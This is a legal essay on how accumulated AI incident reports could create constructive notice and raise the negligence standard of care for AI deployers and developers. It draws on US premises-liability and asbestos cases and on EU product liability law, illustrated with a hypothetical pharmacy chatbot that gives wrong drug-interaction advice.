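# How accumulated AI incident reports should raise the standard of care

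## What negligence law asks and what AI incident records are

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people and organisations pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Carelessness depends partly on knowledge. A shopkeeper who has heard that the stairs are rotten has to do more about them than one who could not have found out. Public databases now hold thousands of reports of AI systems causing harm, so an organisation that uses AI can read about others' failures before it has one of its own. The legal question is how far those reports change what the organisation should know, and how much more care it then owes.

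Suppose a regional pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chain rents the underlying language model from an AI company and supplies the instructions and product pages. A customer asks whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot says she can, and two days later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. During the previous year, three reports in a public database had described other retailers' chatbots wrongly telling customers that two drugs were safe together. Nobody at the chain had read them. Should the chain have known about this risk?

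The customer's lawyer can point out that a five-minute search would have turned up all three reports. The chain can answer that the reports involved other companies' chatbots, and that no pharmacy it knows of reads AI incident databases. American courts already have tools for resolving such disputes, though judges developed many of them in cases about wet floors and faulty machines.

### The elements of negligence

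In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court listed four things that the plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove: a duty to meet a standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) counts five elements because it splits causation into factual and proximate cause. The breach is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if the injury is related closely enough to the carelessness that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible.

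The pharmacy's customer can easily show much of this. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants seldom contest duty, because modern courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Her internal bleeding is plainly an injury. If the chatbot had only misquoted a price, many courts would have rejected her negligence claim, because they tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law. If a pharmacist's check would have caught the chatbot's error, the lack of a check was a factual cause of her injury.

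That leaves breach, which depends on the standard of care. This is the level of caution the law requires of a reasonable person or organisation in the circumstances. The standard is objective. In Choi's example, courts hold a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver to the same standard. They also do not excuse careless conduct because it is common across an industry.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American tort law in volumes called Restatements. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, sets out how the third Restatement defines reasonable care. Its main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions against it. This is a version in words of a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case, under which leaving out a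 precaution is careless when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The Restatement's reporters added the word "foreseeable" to P and L. What counts is the estimate a reasonable person would have made beforehand, which may differ a good deal from the true figure.

Suppose that having a pharmacist approve every answer about drug combinations would cost the chain $40,000 a year, and that a serious injury would cause a $2 million loss. If a careful manager without the reports would have put the yearly chance of such an injury at 1 in 200, P × L is $10,000 and the chain may skip the check. If the three reports would have raised that estimate to 1 in 20, P × L is $100,000 and skipping the check is careless. Juries rarely see figures like these, and whether three reports could justify so large an increase is a question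 of evidence. In general, though, the standard remains reasonable care, and meeting it requires more precaution as the foreseeable risk rises. A good report may also lower B by describing a fix that someone else has already worked out.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. Because a lot can depend on how broadly the kind is defined, Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk broadly (chatbots give dangerous medical advice) and defendants to describe it narrowly (this model, this pair of drugs, this phrasing of the question). When deciding breach, most American courts favour the broader description. Abungu borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent because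 they created the same range of dangers. Courts attend more closely to the particular injury when deciding proximate cause.

The third Restatement limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky repeats its standard example, a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot. Handing her the gun was careless because someone might be shot. Nobody was, so the claim for the injured foot fails. Similarly, reports that a chatbot gave bad drug advice help a customer who received such advice, but do little for one whose medical records it leaked.

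### Actual and constructive notice

Lawyers call knowledge of a hazard "notice". A defendant has actual notice if it knew of the hazard, and constructive notice if the law treats it as knowing because reasonable attention would have revealed the hazard. The pharmacy chain had no actual notice of the three reports, so the customer has to rely on constructive notice.

Constructive notice is most familiar from cases about hazards on shop floors. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1011. Constructive Notice Regarding Dangerous Conditions on Property* (2024), a model jury instruction, has jurors decide whether a hazard existed long enough for the owner to discover and deal with it. Owners must make reasonable inspections, and jurors may count a missed inspection against them. The chain's nearest equivalent to a shop floor is its chatbot's conversation log. If that log held a dozen similar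 mistakes and nobody had looked at it for six months, the customer would have a fairly ordinary constructive-notice argument.

The three reports are harder for the customer to use because they concern other people's floors. The customer has to show that reasonable care included looking beyond the chain's own business. Zipursky provides support for this in principle, citing a comment in the third Restatement that reasonable care sometimes requires a person to seek information about a risk. It is much less clear how much searching that requires. Choi, writing about the people who build AI models, suggests that courts would expect them to know the techniques in common use but not to keep up with cutting-edge research. Under a similar standard, an organisation that uses AI would fall short of reasonable care if it had missed a notorious failure, but not if it had missed a single obscure report.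 Three reports about the same mistake in the same line of business fall somewhere in between.

Abungu stresses that courts look to what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, to keep hindsight out, so a report published after the injury gives the defendant no notice. If an engineer at the chain had read the reports and told nobody, a court would have to decide whether the chain knew. A provision of Florida's commercial code, which the Florida Senate publishes, treats an organisation as having notice from the moment the information would have reached the right person if the organisation had exercised due diligence, meaning reasonable routines for passing on significant information. That rule governs commercial transactions and does not bind a court in a negligence case, but it is a sensible description of how a careful company handles bad news.

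Notice can affect a case at four points. The first is whether a duty exists, though this depends on the state. Abungu reports that most state courts still weigh foreseeability when deciding on duty, which is a question for the judge, while Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others leave foreseeability to the jury. The three reports might therefore help the customer get past the judge in some states but would matter only later in others. The second is breach, where notice raises the foreseeable risk and with it the care the chain owes.

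It can also create a duty to warn. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1003. Unsafe Conditions*, an owner who knew or should have known of an unreasonable risk must repair the condition, protect people from it or warn them adequately. A chain that could not make its chatbot reliable might still have posted a notice above the chat window telling customers to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines.

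The two kinds of notice differ in their effect on punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish. Most states require more than ordinary carelessness, something closer to conscious disregard of a known danger. A plaintiff could seldom show that with reports nobody at the chain had read, but might if someone had emailed the reports to the head of online sales and the chain had then decided to do nothing.

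### Deployers and developers

The pharmacy chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The company that trained the model is a developer. Some companies are both, such as OpenAI, which builds the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. When the developer and deployer are different companies, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, records them separately. For example, it lists the software company Kronos as developer and Starbucks as deployer in an entry on work schedules that allegedly left Starbucks employees with unstable hours and finances.

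Developers and deployers have different information and different ways to prevent harm. A developer can test the model before release, knows something about its training data and hears complaints from many customers. It can retrain the model or build in safeguards. A deployer sees its own users, its own conversation logs and the setting in which people rely on the answers. It can keep the chatbot from answering certain questions, have a person check answers before they reach the customer, post a warning, or switch the chatbot off. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses incident reports to identify six mechanisms of harm. Two of them, failures of human oversight and harm from the way a system is integrated into its setting, are largely within the deployer's control.

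Public incident reports are therefore especially important to deployers. A developer with thousands of business customers has private information from all of them. The pharmacy chain doesn't, and a public database is the closest substitute it can get.

Much of the legal writing on foreseeability and AI concerns developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that public warnings from AI experts make it easier to call serious misuse of a model foreseeable. Abungu goes further and argues that developers should get no benefit from the unpredictability of their systems, because they chose opaque designs for performance when more transparent ones existed. This argument seems overstated for general-purpose chatbots, since no decision tree could do the same job, but it fits the pharmacy better. The chain chose to let a language model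 answer instead of using established software that checks pairs of drugs against a list of known interactions.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that treating AI failures as a foreseeable class, as some scholars would, helps to show that somebody owed a duty but leaves open how to divide fault among the parties whose conduct led to the harm. If the three reports were public, for example, the developer could have read them too.

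### Whether users can foresee an AI system's errors

A user may know that chatbots sometimes give bad drug advice without knowing whether a particular answer is bad. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) bases an argument on this distinction. Some AI tools copy human abilities, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, and anyone can see when they fail. Others are useful because they find patterns that people cannot find, so the user may have no way to tell a mistake from an insight. Selbst's example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which in 2016 made an excellent move so odd that one expert took it for a mistake.

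A doctor reading an AI treatment recommendation can foresee both the kind of harm a wrong treatment would cause and who would suffer it. But however careful the doctor is, they cannot tell at that moment whether to follow the advice. Selbst concludes that in many such cases courts can hold the user liable for every error or for none, and that they will probably prefer none. AI might then reduce total injuries while leaving the people it does injure without a remedy.

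Selbst notes that this assumes using the AI was reasonable to begin with. Incident reports bear on that assumption. The doctor has to judge one recommendation in real time, whereas a deployer decides months ahead which questions the system may answer and who checks the results. The deployer can foresee that some answers will be wrong without knowing which ones. The pharmacy's error was also easier to catch, since a pharmacist would have recognised it at once, even though the customer could not.

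Selbst thought that cataloguing the cases AI systems get wrong might reveal patterns in errors that had seemed mysterious, and that precautions against those errors could then become part of reasonable care. Staff at Duke University's hospitals who worked with a sepsis-detection tool did develop an intuition for it over time. But Selbst doubted that such patterns would emerge by themselves, because technology companies are secretive, the technology changes quickly, and each system, trained on local data, would probably fail in its own way.

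The worry about local data has weakened the most. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a field in which a few companies supply general-purpose models for a very wide range of uses. Two retailers' chatbots may well run on the same model, so a failure at one is better evidence about the other than Selbst had reason to expect. The speed at which models change remains a problem, because a report about last year's model may describe a fault that the developer has since fixed.

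### The public records

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database to stop companies from repeating the same mistakes. The database began with more than 1,000 reports, mostly articles from the popular, trade and academic press, and it groups all reports about one event under a single number. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, a reputation management specialist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically picks events out of the news. All three depend heavily on press coverage, so their totals do not measure how often harm occurs.

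In AI, an "incident" usually means an event in which a system caused or contributed to actual harm. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a near miss. This can confuse readers who come from aviation, where an incident is an event that raised the risk of an accident.

McGregor was writing for companies like the pharmacy chain. One of the paper's imagined users is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" brings up 40 reports, including one about a man who was arrested after his post saying "good morning" was translated as "attack them." The officer learns that no technical fix can rule out such errors, but that clearly labelling machine translations reduces the danger. Once people list and share bad outcomes, McGregor wrote, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms." That is too hopeful about how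 companies behave, since the pharmacy chain in the example did proceed in ignorance. Read as a claim about what companies should know, it comes close to constructive notice, though McGregor was writing about how to persuade colleagues, not about liability. A court would still want proof that a reasonable deployer would have searched the reports and found incidents involving systems similar enough to its own to matter.

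The natural comparison for AI incident records is with two public databases run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). MAUDE holds reports of harm from medical devices, and FAERS holds reports of suspected side effects of drugs. Companies, professionals and patients submit these reports while the products are in use. Researchers and courts have spent decades working out what the reports can prove, but nobody has yet had time to do the same for AI.

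## When earlier incidents put a property owner on notice

American courts developed much of the law of constructive notice in suits against the owners of shops, museums and apartment buildings. The simplest cases involve something lying on the ground. In *Gordon v American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a man slipped on the museum's front steps and, in midair, saw a piece of white, waxy paper next to his foot. A jury held the museum responsible, but the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the case.

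The judges wrote that an owner has constructive notice of a defect only if it is visible and apparent and has existed long enough for the owner's employees to find and fix it. Nobody had seen the paper before Gordon fell, and he did not describe it as dirty or worn, which might have suggested that it had been there for a while. It could have landed on the step seconds earlier. Gordon also argued that the museum knew about litter in general, and that he had seen other papers on another part of the steps about ten minutes before he fell. The judges held that neither fact was enough, because the museum needed notice of the particular paper he slipped on.

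This rule would help the pharmacy chain from the opening example. Under *Gordon*, knowing that chatbots make mistakes is too general to count as notice, just as knowing that museum visitors drop litter is. Three reports about other retailers' chatbots closely resemble the papers on another part of the steps, which did not give the museum notice either.

Notice is even harder for an injured person to prove when the defect is hidden. In *Grossman v City of New York* (2018), a table collapsed under the plaintiff, allegedly because of water damage. New York appeal judges applied *Gordon* and found no constructive notice, since a reasonable inspection would not have revealed that the table was weak. A chatbot's faults are also hidden until somebody asks the right question. But the chain's staff could ask the chatbot a few hundred questions about drug combinations in an afternoon, so a court would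 have to decide whether a reasonable inspection includes such testing.

### Timberwalk and the five factors

Crime on an owner's property raises a problem closer to the one raised by AI incident reports. The hazard is a future crime, and the main evidence for it is earlier crimes, sometimes against other people in other places. The Texas Supreme Court set out a method for weighing that evidence in *Timberwalk Apartments, Partners, Inc. v. Cain* (1998), in an opinion by Justice Hecht.

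At about 3 a.m. one Sunday, an intruder raped Tammy Cain in the bedroom of her Houston apartment. She sued the owners of the 300-apartment complex and their management company for failing to provide adequate security, including pin locks for the sliding glass doors, working access gates, proper lighting and guards. The two sides disagreed about much, including whether the glass door had been locked, but they largely agreed on the history of crime in the area.

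The only serious crimes ever reported at the complex were the burglary of one car and the theft of another. In the year before the attack, the police had received eleven calls reporting sexual assaults within a mile. Four came from apartment complexes, one of which bordered Timberwalk. Incident reports showed that only one of the eleven callers had reported an actual crime, and it did not involve rape. (Hecht later counts one sexual assault within a mile that year, presumably the same event.) There had been six assault-type crimes at all the apartment complexes in the area combined, a total that the defendants' expert called "astonishingly low".

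In Texas a person generally has no duty to protect others from criminals. An exception applies to someone who controls a property and knows, or has reason to know, of an unreasonable and foreseeable risk to the people invited onto it. The judge decides whether the exception applies. Hecht held that judges should consider five features of earlier crimes, based on what the owner knew or should have known at the time.

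The first factor, proximity, requires evidence of crime on the property or very close by, and citywide statistics are not enough on their own. Recency and frequency are considered together. Many crimes in a short period make another more foreseeable, while a few spread over many years make it less foreseeable. Similarity does not require identical crimes. A string of assaults and robberies makes murder or rape foreseeable, but in an earlier case the court held that four incidents of vandalism and a stolen refrigerator did not make a stabbing foreseeable. Burglary is in between because a burglar who enters an apartment may find someone at home.

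The fifth factor, publicity, concerns how the owner could have learned of the crimes. Landlords often know of crimes on their own premises because tenants tell them. Earlier crimes cannot make the next one foreseeable if nobody knew or should have known about them. Hecht wrote that owners "bear no duty to regularly inspect criminal records" to find out how much crime there is in the area, but a landlord can be expected to know of crime that is widely publicised.

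Judges must weigh the five factors together, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a plaintiff needs fewer earlier crimes if they closely resemble the new one. Cain's case was weak on all five. Hecht found no evidence that the media had reported any of the neighbourhood crimes or that the owners had any way of knowing about them. He concluded that the rape was "in no way foreseeable" to the owners, so they owed her no extra security. Her claim against the management company survived because the company had never argued that it owed her no duty.

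Justice Spector agreed that Cain should lose to the owners but objected to making earlier nearby crimes a requirement. Spector argued that some places attract crime by their nature, and that an owner can foresee crime there before any has occurred.

### Ten robberies and a murder

Ten years later the same court showed how hard the test can be to meet. Shortly after midnight on 18 February 2002, Luis Gutierrez and his wife were leaving a movie theatre at the Quarry Market, a 53-acre mall in San Antonio, when someone in a ski mask opened fire. Gutierrez died of four gunshot wounds. His family sued Trammell Crow, the company that managed the mall, for providing too little security, and a jury awarded them more than $5 million.

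In the two years before the murder in *Trammell Crow Central Texas, Ltd. v. Gutierrez*, people had reported 227 crimes at the mall. Most were thefts and other property crimes, and the judges set those aside along with thirteen simple assaults and a weapons offence, leaving ten robberies. In one, two men followed a man back into the same theatre at half past midnight, beat him and took his money. In another, a robber pointed what looked like an Uzi at a couple in the parking lot and threatened to kill them. The state court of appeals saw "no doubt" that these crimes were similar enough to the murder, reasoning that an armed robber may well shoot somebody.

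The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 2008. Nobody disputed proximity or publicity, since all ten robberies had happened at the mall and Trammell Crow knew about them. Justice Willett's opinion in *Trammell Crow Central Texas, Ltd. v. Maria Gutierrez* relied on the other factors. Ten violent crimes in 23 months came to one every 69 days. In an earlier case, the court had found a rape foreseeable where the area had seen 190 violent crimes in two years, or about one every four days. Trammell Crow's expert also put the daily odds of suffering a violent crime at 1,637,630 to 1 at the mall, compared with 44,760 to 1 for a San Antonio resident.

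The family objected that the mall and the city were not comparable, and Willett conceded that such figures were imperfect and could not settle the question alone. The comparison probably made the mall look safer than it was, since a shopper is there for an hour or two and a resident may be in the city all day. But it was still an attempt to measure crime relative to the number of people who might have suffered it, which a count of ten crimes does not do.

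To assess similarity, Willett looked for differences between the earlier robberies and the murder. The robbers had mostly demanded property before doing anything else. None had fired a gun, and no victim had been seriously hurt. Gutierrez's killer said nothing and shot from behind, at a distance. Willett concluded that the murder was too unlike the earlier crimes for Trammell Crow to have foreseen it, and the family received nothing.

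Willett's ruling is hard to reconcile with *Timberwalk*. He repeated Hecht's statement that a string of robberies can make a murder foreseeable, then held that ten robberies, at least three of them with guns, had not made this one foreseeable. Almost any new event will look unprecedented if a judge describes it in enough detail. Abungu expects AI defendants to press for the same kind of narrow description of the risk that succeeded in the Quarry Market case.

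Four of the nine justices, including Hecht, would have reached the same result on different grounds. Chief Justice Jefferson, concurring in *Trammell Crow Central Texas, Ltd. v. Maria Gutierrez*, thought a robbery and murder were plainly foreseeable at a mall with that record. But he considered the risk small and the burden of preventing such an attack enormous, and said the law should not require "snipers on the roof". He also quoted the legal scholar Robert Weisberg's complaint that the test doesn't specify how many earlier crimes a plaintiff needs or how similar they must be.

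Jefferson's approach is more honest because it lets a judge say that a precaution costs too much for the risk, without pretending that nobody could have seen the danger. The Texas court later moved some way towards it. In *UDR Texas Properties, L.P. v. Petrie*, Justice Brown reversed a decision for a man who had been robbed in an apartment complex's parking lot, because the lower court had not properly considered whether the risk was unreasonable as well as foreseeable. According to La Fetra (2017), in *Score one for "reasonable" application of tort liability*, published by a group that had filed a brief in the case, deciding whether a risk is unreasonable means weighing it against the burden on the owner.

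Plaintiffs sometimes get past the test. In *Jenkins v. C.R.E.S. Management, L.L.C.* (2016), a man opened his apartment door at three in the morning and a stranger shot him in the elbow. The complex's own crime log listed fourteen residential burglaries, seven aggravated assaults and a sexual assault in the previous year. The trial judge had excluded the burglaries because they were only property crimes. Judge Owen, writing for a federal appeals court applying Texas law, held that they counted and that the shooting might have been foreseeable. The log mattered a good deal because the owner could not deny knowing about the crimes it listed.

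### California's sliding scale

The California Supreme Court took a broader view in *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985). A gunman shot Dr Mervyn Isaacs in the chest in a hospital parking lot in Pasadena. People had threatened others with knives and a rifle around the emergency room across the street, but Isaacs had no evidence of an earlier assault in the lot itself, and the trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide. Chief Justice Bird held for a unanimous court that this was a mistake. Earlier similar incidents help to show that a crime was foreseeable, but a plaintiff can rely on all the circumstances, which here included the emergency room's clientele, the high crime rate in the area and two lights that were out that night.

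Bird objected to requiring earlier incidents mainly because the first victim would always lose. An owner would get "one free assault" before anyone could hold it responsible, however obvious the danger was. She also doubted that judges could say consistently how similar, recent or near the earlier incidents had to be, and *Gutierrez* suggests that she was right.

Eight years later, in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the court limited *Isaacs*. An armed man had raped Ann M., an employee of a photo shop in a San Diego shopping centre, and she argued that the centre should have hired security patrols. Justice Panelli rejected her claim by applying a principle that *Isaacs* had also accepted, that the more burdensome a precaution is, the more foreseeable the harm must be before the law requires it. Guards are expensive, and nobody knows how many it takes to deter crime. A plaintiff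 who says an owner should have hired them must therefore show a high degree of foreseeability, which will rarely be possible without earlier violence on the same premises. Justice Mosk, who had joined *Isaacs*, dissented, arguing that his colleagues had revived the rule they rejected in 1985.

The scale can also require simple precautions when earlier incidents don't justify more burdensome ones. In *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), a bar's guard saw that a fight was likely between a customer and a hostile group and told the customer to leave. The group followed him to the parking lot, where more men joined in and fractured his skull. The California Supreme Court held that the bar's history did not oblige it to employ guards, but that once its guard had seen the danger, the bar had to take simple steps, such as trying to dissuade the group from following. The court also rejected a lower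 court's view that only an earlier "coordinated gang attack" would have been similar enough.

This scale is similar to the Hand formula. On the earlier figures for the pharmacy, the pharmacist's $40,000 check is worth requiring once the yearly chance of a $2 million injury exceeds 1 in 50, if the check prevents every such injury. A warning above the chat window might cost $1,000 a year, and even if it prevented only half of the injuries, it would be worth requiring at any chance above 1 in 1,000. The careful manager who had not read the three reports put the chance at 1 in 200. That estimate was already high enough to require the warning, but the chain needed the reports to learn that the pharmacist's check was required too. Panelli was stricter in one respect, because he wanted evidence of earlier violence on the premises, while Hand asked only for a probability.

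In *Ann M.*, Panelli also accepted that landowners must use reasonable care to discover crime on their own land. The shopping centre's standard practice was to record violent crimes, and its records showed none before the rape, which helped its defence. In *Jenkins* the owner's log hurt it. A deployer that logs its chatbot's mistakes likewise creates a record that could help or hurt it. Logging is still safer than it looks, because an owner that keeps no log may have to explain why it never checked.

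### The five factors applied to a chatbot

Because these cases concern harm by criminals, they probably require more of a plaintiff than a court would in a suit against the pharmacy chain. Landlords and malls can start from the rule that nobody has to protect others from crime. The chain put the chatbot on its own website, so its duty of reasonable care is hardly in doubt, and the five factors would help a jury decide whether it had been careless. The crime cases would fit much better if a fraudster had tricked the chatbot into revealing customers' prescriptions.

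Similarity is the factor that most favors the customer, because all three reports described the same mistake, in the same trade, as the one that put her in hospital. A defense lawyer would rely on *Gutierrez* to reply that the reports involved other drugs and differently worded questions, and perhaps that none of the earlier customers was harmed. *Delgado* answers the point about wording well. A Texas judge would give the lack of earlier injuries more weight than it deserves, since whether a wrong answer about blood thinners hurts someone depends largely on who happens to ask.

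Three reports in a year is not many, but under *Timberwalk* close similarity can make up for low numbers. Neither the chain nor the customer can calculate the kind of rate that the mall's expert did, because they cannot work out how many questions about medicines the other retailers' chatbots had answered correctly.

An incident from last year may already be out of date for a chatbot, though it would be recent for a building. But if the chain is still running the old version of the model, an old report is as useful as a new one. Bird's treatment of recency in *Isaacs* suits software well, because the question should be whether the fault is still there. She rejected a fixed three-year cut-off and noted that a nearly identical incident from five years ago might prove more than a dissimilar one from three years ago.

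The customer's case is weakest on publicity. The chain will argue that a retailer need not search an AI incident database, just as a landlord need not regularly inspect police records. She can reply that the search takes five minutes, and that courts expect experts to follow the literature in their field. A pharmacy chain is an expert on drug interactions, whereas landlords are not experts on crime. If one of the three failures had made the national news, Hecht's remark about widely publicised crime would apply, and the chain should have known about the failure even if no one had entered it in a database. But a report that only a database search would have found adds little under *Timberwalk*, and I expect a Texas court would side with the chain here.

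Proximity is the hardest factor to apply to chatbots. Distance matters in the crime cases because neighbouring buildings share causes of crime, such as streets and offenders. Chatbots have no neighbourhood, so a court would have to ask directly which causes of failure two systems share. The most obvious is the model. If the other retailers rented the same model as the chain, the three reports may describe the defect that injured the customer, which would also help considerably in meeting the requirement in *Gordon* for notice of the particular condition. The use matters as well, because a model that is unreliable about medicines may do no harm when a law firm has it summarise contracts. So does the kind of user, because a hospital pharmacist would probably catch a wrong answer that a shopper would miss.

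Courts already disagree about a similar question: whether crimes at one branch of a business count as notice for another. Hecht cited an Iowa decision that crimes at a company's other malls proved nothing about the mall in dispute, and an Arkansas decision that considered crime at all of a bank's cash machines. In *Isaacs*, Bird approved a ruling that considered frequent night-time robberies at other 7-Eleven stores. Panelli left open the possibility that violence at a very similar business nearby would be enough.

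Hecht took the narrower view, writing that several crimes at one cash machine in a rough area do not make crime more likely at every machine the bank owns. That is true of muggings, because the risk depends on the location. But if a flaw in the machines' software let thieves empty customers' accounts, the first theft would be strong evidence of a risk at every machine running that software, however far away. Copies of an AI model share faults in this way, which buildings generally do not, so a court that applied the geographic rule unchanged to AI incidents would exclude some of the best evidence available.

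Deployers that use the same model may not share the same fault, however, because each adds its own instructions, documents and filters. If one retailer's chatbot failed because someone had loaded an out-of-date list of drug interactions, the report has little bearing on a chain that uses the same model with a current list. A court could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the retailer's additions only if the report recorded the model, its version and what the retailer had added.

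## When published knowledge binds manufacturers, employers and professionals

In *Timberwalk*, the Texas Supreme Court said that landlords need not regularly search police records. Courts expect more of people whose work requires them to follow a field. They are strictest with manufacturers, who must know what researchers have published about their products. They require less knowledge from an employer or a doctor who only uses a product, and most deployers of AI likewise only use it.

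### Asbestos and the expert manufacturer

Clarence Borel began installing insulation in 1936. The work covered him in asbestos dust, which he blew out of his nose by the handful at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 doctors told him he had asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs. The next year surgeons removed a lung and found cancer, and he died before his case came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, upheld a jury's verdict against six companies that had made the insulation.

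The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. Judge Wisdom responded by citing earlier publications. In 1924, a doctor in England described a case in someone who had woven asbestos for twenty years. Many more appeared in medical journals over the next decade, including cases among insulation workers by 1934. In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions, and in 1947 a body of industrial hygienists suggested a limit for asbestos dust in the air. One of the companies' expert witnesses agreed that the danger had been fairly common knowledge in the 1930s.

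The companies relied on a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But the disease usually takes at least ten years to appear, and a careful reader in 1945 would have noticed that 95% of these workers had been in the trade for less than ten. The researchers themselves had recommended ventilation and respirators. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and colleagues published a study of 1,522 insulation workers that found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the men they examined, and in more than nine out of ten of those with over forty years' experience. For the same reason, a deployer should take little reassurance from finding no reports about a six-month-old AI system.

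Wisdom held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and skill. It must keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that it knows about them. It must also test its own product, which none of the six companies had done, and it cannot wait for others "to sound the hue and cry". Constructive notice requires much less of a landlord. Wisdom's main justification was that manufacturers know things that users do not. An insulation worker has a right to decide whether to run a risk, but he can exercise that right only if someone tells him about the risk.

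The verdict rested on strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay without proof that it was careless. *Borel* still bears on negligence, because Wisdom explained that when the alleged defect is a missing warning, the danger has to be foreseeable, as in negligence. The distinction seems to have confused the jury, which found that two of the companies had not been negligent in failing to warn of the danger but held them strictly liable for the same failure. Wisdom called the findings puzzling but let the verdict stand.

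The companies also argued in their defence that the insulation contractors, who had bought the product and employed the workers, should pass on any warning. Those contractors were in much the same position as an AI deployer today. Wisdom replied that a manufacturer's warning must be reasonably likely to reach the person at risk, though he accepted that a manufacturer is generally not to blame if a contractor learns of the danger and deliberately ignores it.

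Three of the companies had put labels on their packages in 1964 and 1966. The labels said that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful", and advised workers to avoid breathing the dust. Wisdom pointed out that they did not mention fatal illness, and called the advice "black humor" because insulation workers could not follow it. A line under a chat window saying that AI can make mistakes is similarly weak if the company knows that the mistakes could cause internal bleeding.

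### Risks that were "known or knowable"

Courts then had to decide how much science a manufacturer should know. Carl Anderson, an electrician, worked around asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976. When he sued the manufacturers, the trial judge refused to let them show what scientists could have known in those years. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that they could present this evidence, because nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. Under that ruling, a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that was "known or knowable" in light of the best generally recognised scientific and medical knowledge available when it made and sold the product.

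Panelli contrasted this with negligence, where the question is what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about. If a company's own tests showed no danger but other scientists' tests did, the company might reasonably decide not to warn, and so escape liability for negligence. It would still be strictly liable, because the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Mosk thought this distinction often made little practical difference, since under either theory a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of the risk.

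Abungu observes that American courts and policymakers seem increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products, so these rules may apply to AI developers. Under *Anderson*, the three reports in the pharmacy example would do little to help the customer's case against the developer, because three news stories are not generally recognised scientific knowledge. She would have a much stronger case if researchers had tested the same model on drug interactions and published its error rate.

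### The European test of accessible knowledge

A 1985 European directive made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It also gave them a "development-risk defence" if scientific and technical knowledge, when they put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Britain's version depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued Britain because it thought this had turned the rule into a negligence test.

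The Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), in May 1997, but it explained how strict the defence is. Courts presume that the manufacturer has the most advanced knowledge that exists, whatever is normal in the industry. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, said a European manufacturer should know about an American university study in an international English-language journal, but could not be blamed for missing similar research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

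A free English-language database that anyone can search is plainly accessible. Of the tests in this area, this one gives a plaintiff the best chance of arguing that a developer should have known what was in an AI incident database. The developer could still reply that a newspaper story about a chatbot is not scientific or technical knowledge, and that reply is fairly strong when the report gives no details of the system.

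The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 one for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The development-risk defence survives, though member states may restrict it in some circumstances. Courts can now consider what was known not only at the product's launch but throughout the time the manufacturer controlled it, including while the manufacturer could still supply updates. A developer that keeps updating a model therefore cannot rely on what scientists knew on the day it was released. If reports of a serious fault appear six months later, the defence no longer covers that fault.

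Most deployers fall outside the directive because they neither make nor sell the AI system. But a company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer, or if it develops a product for its own use. If the pharmacy chain operated in Europe and presented the chatbot as its own, the customer could try to sue it as a manufacturer. The chain would cite a recital under which information is not a product, and argue that bad information had hurt her. A court would then have to decide whether to treat the chatbot's answer as information, like a page in a book, or as the output of a faulty product.

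### Opacity as a choice

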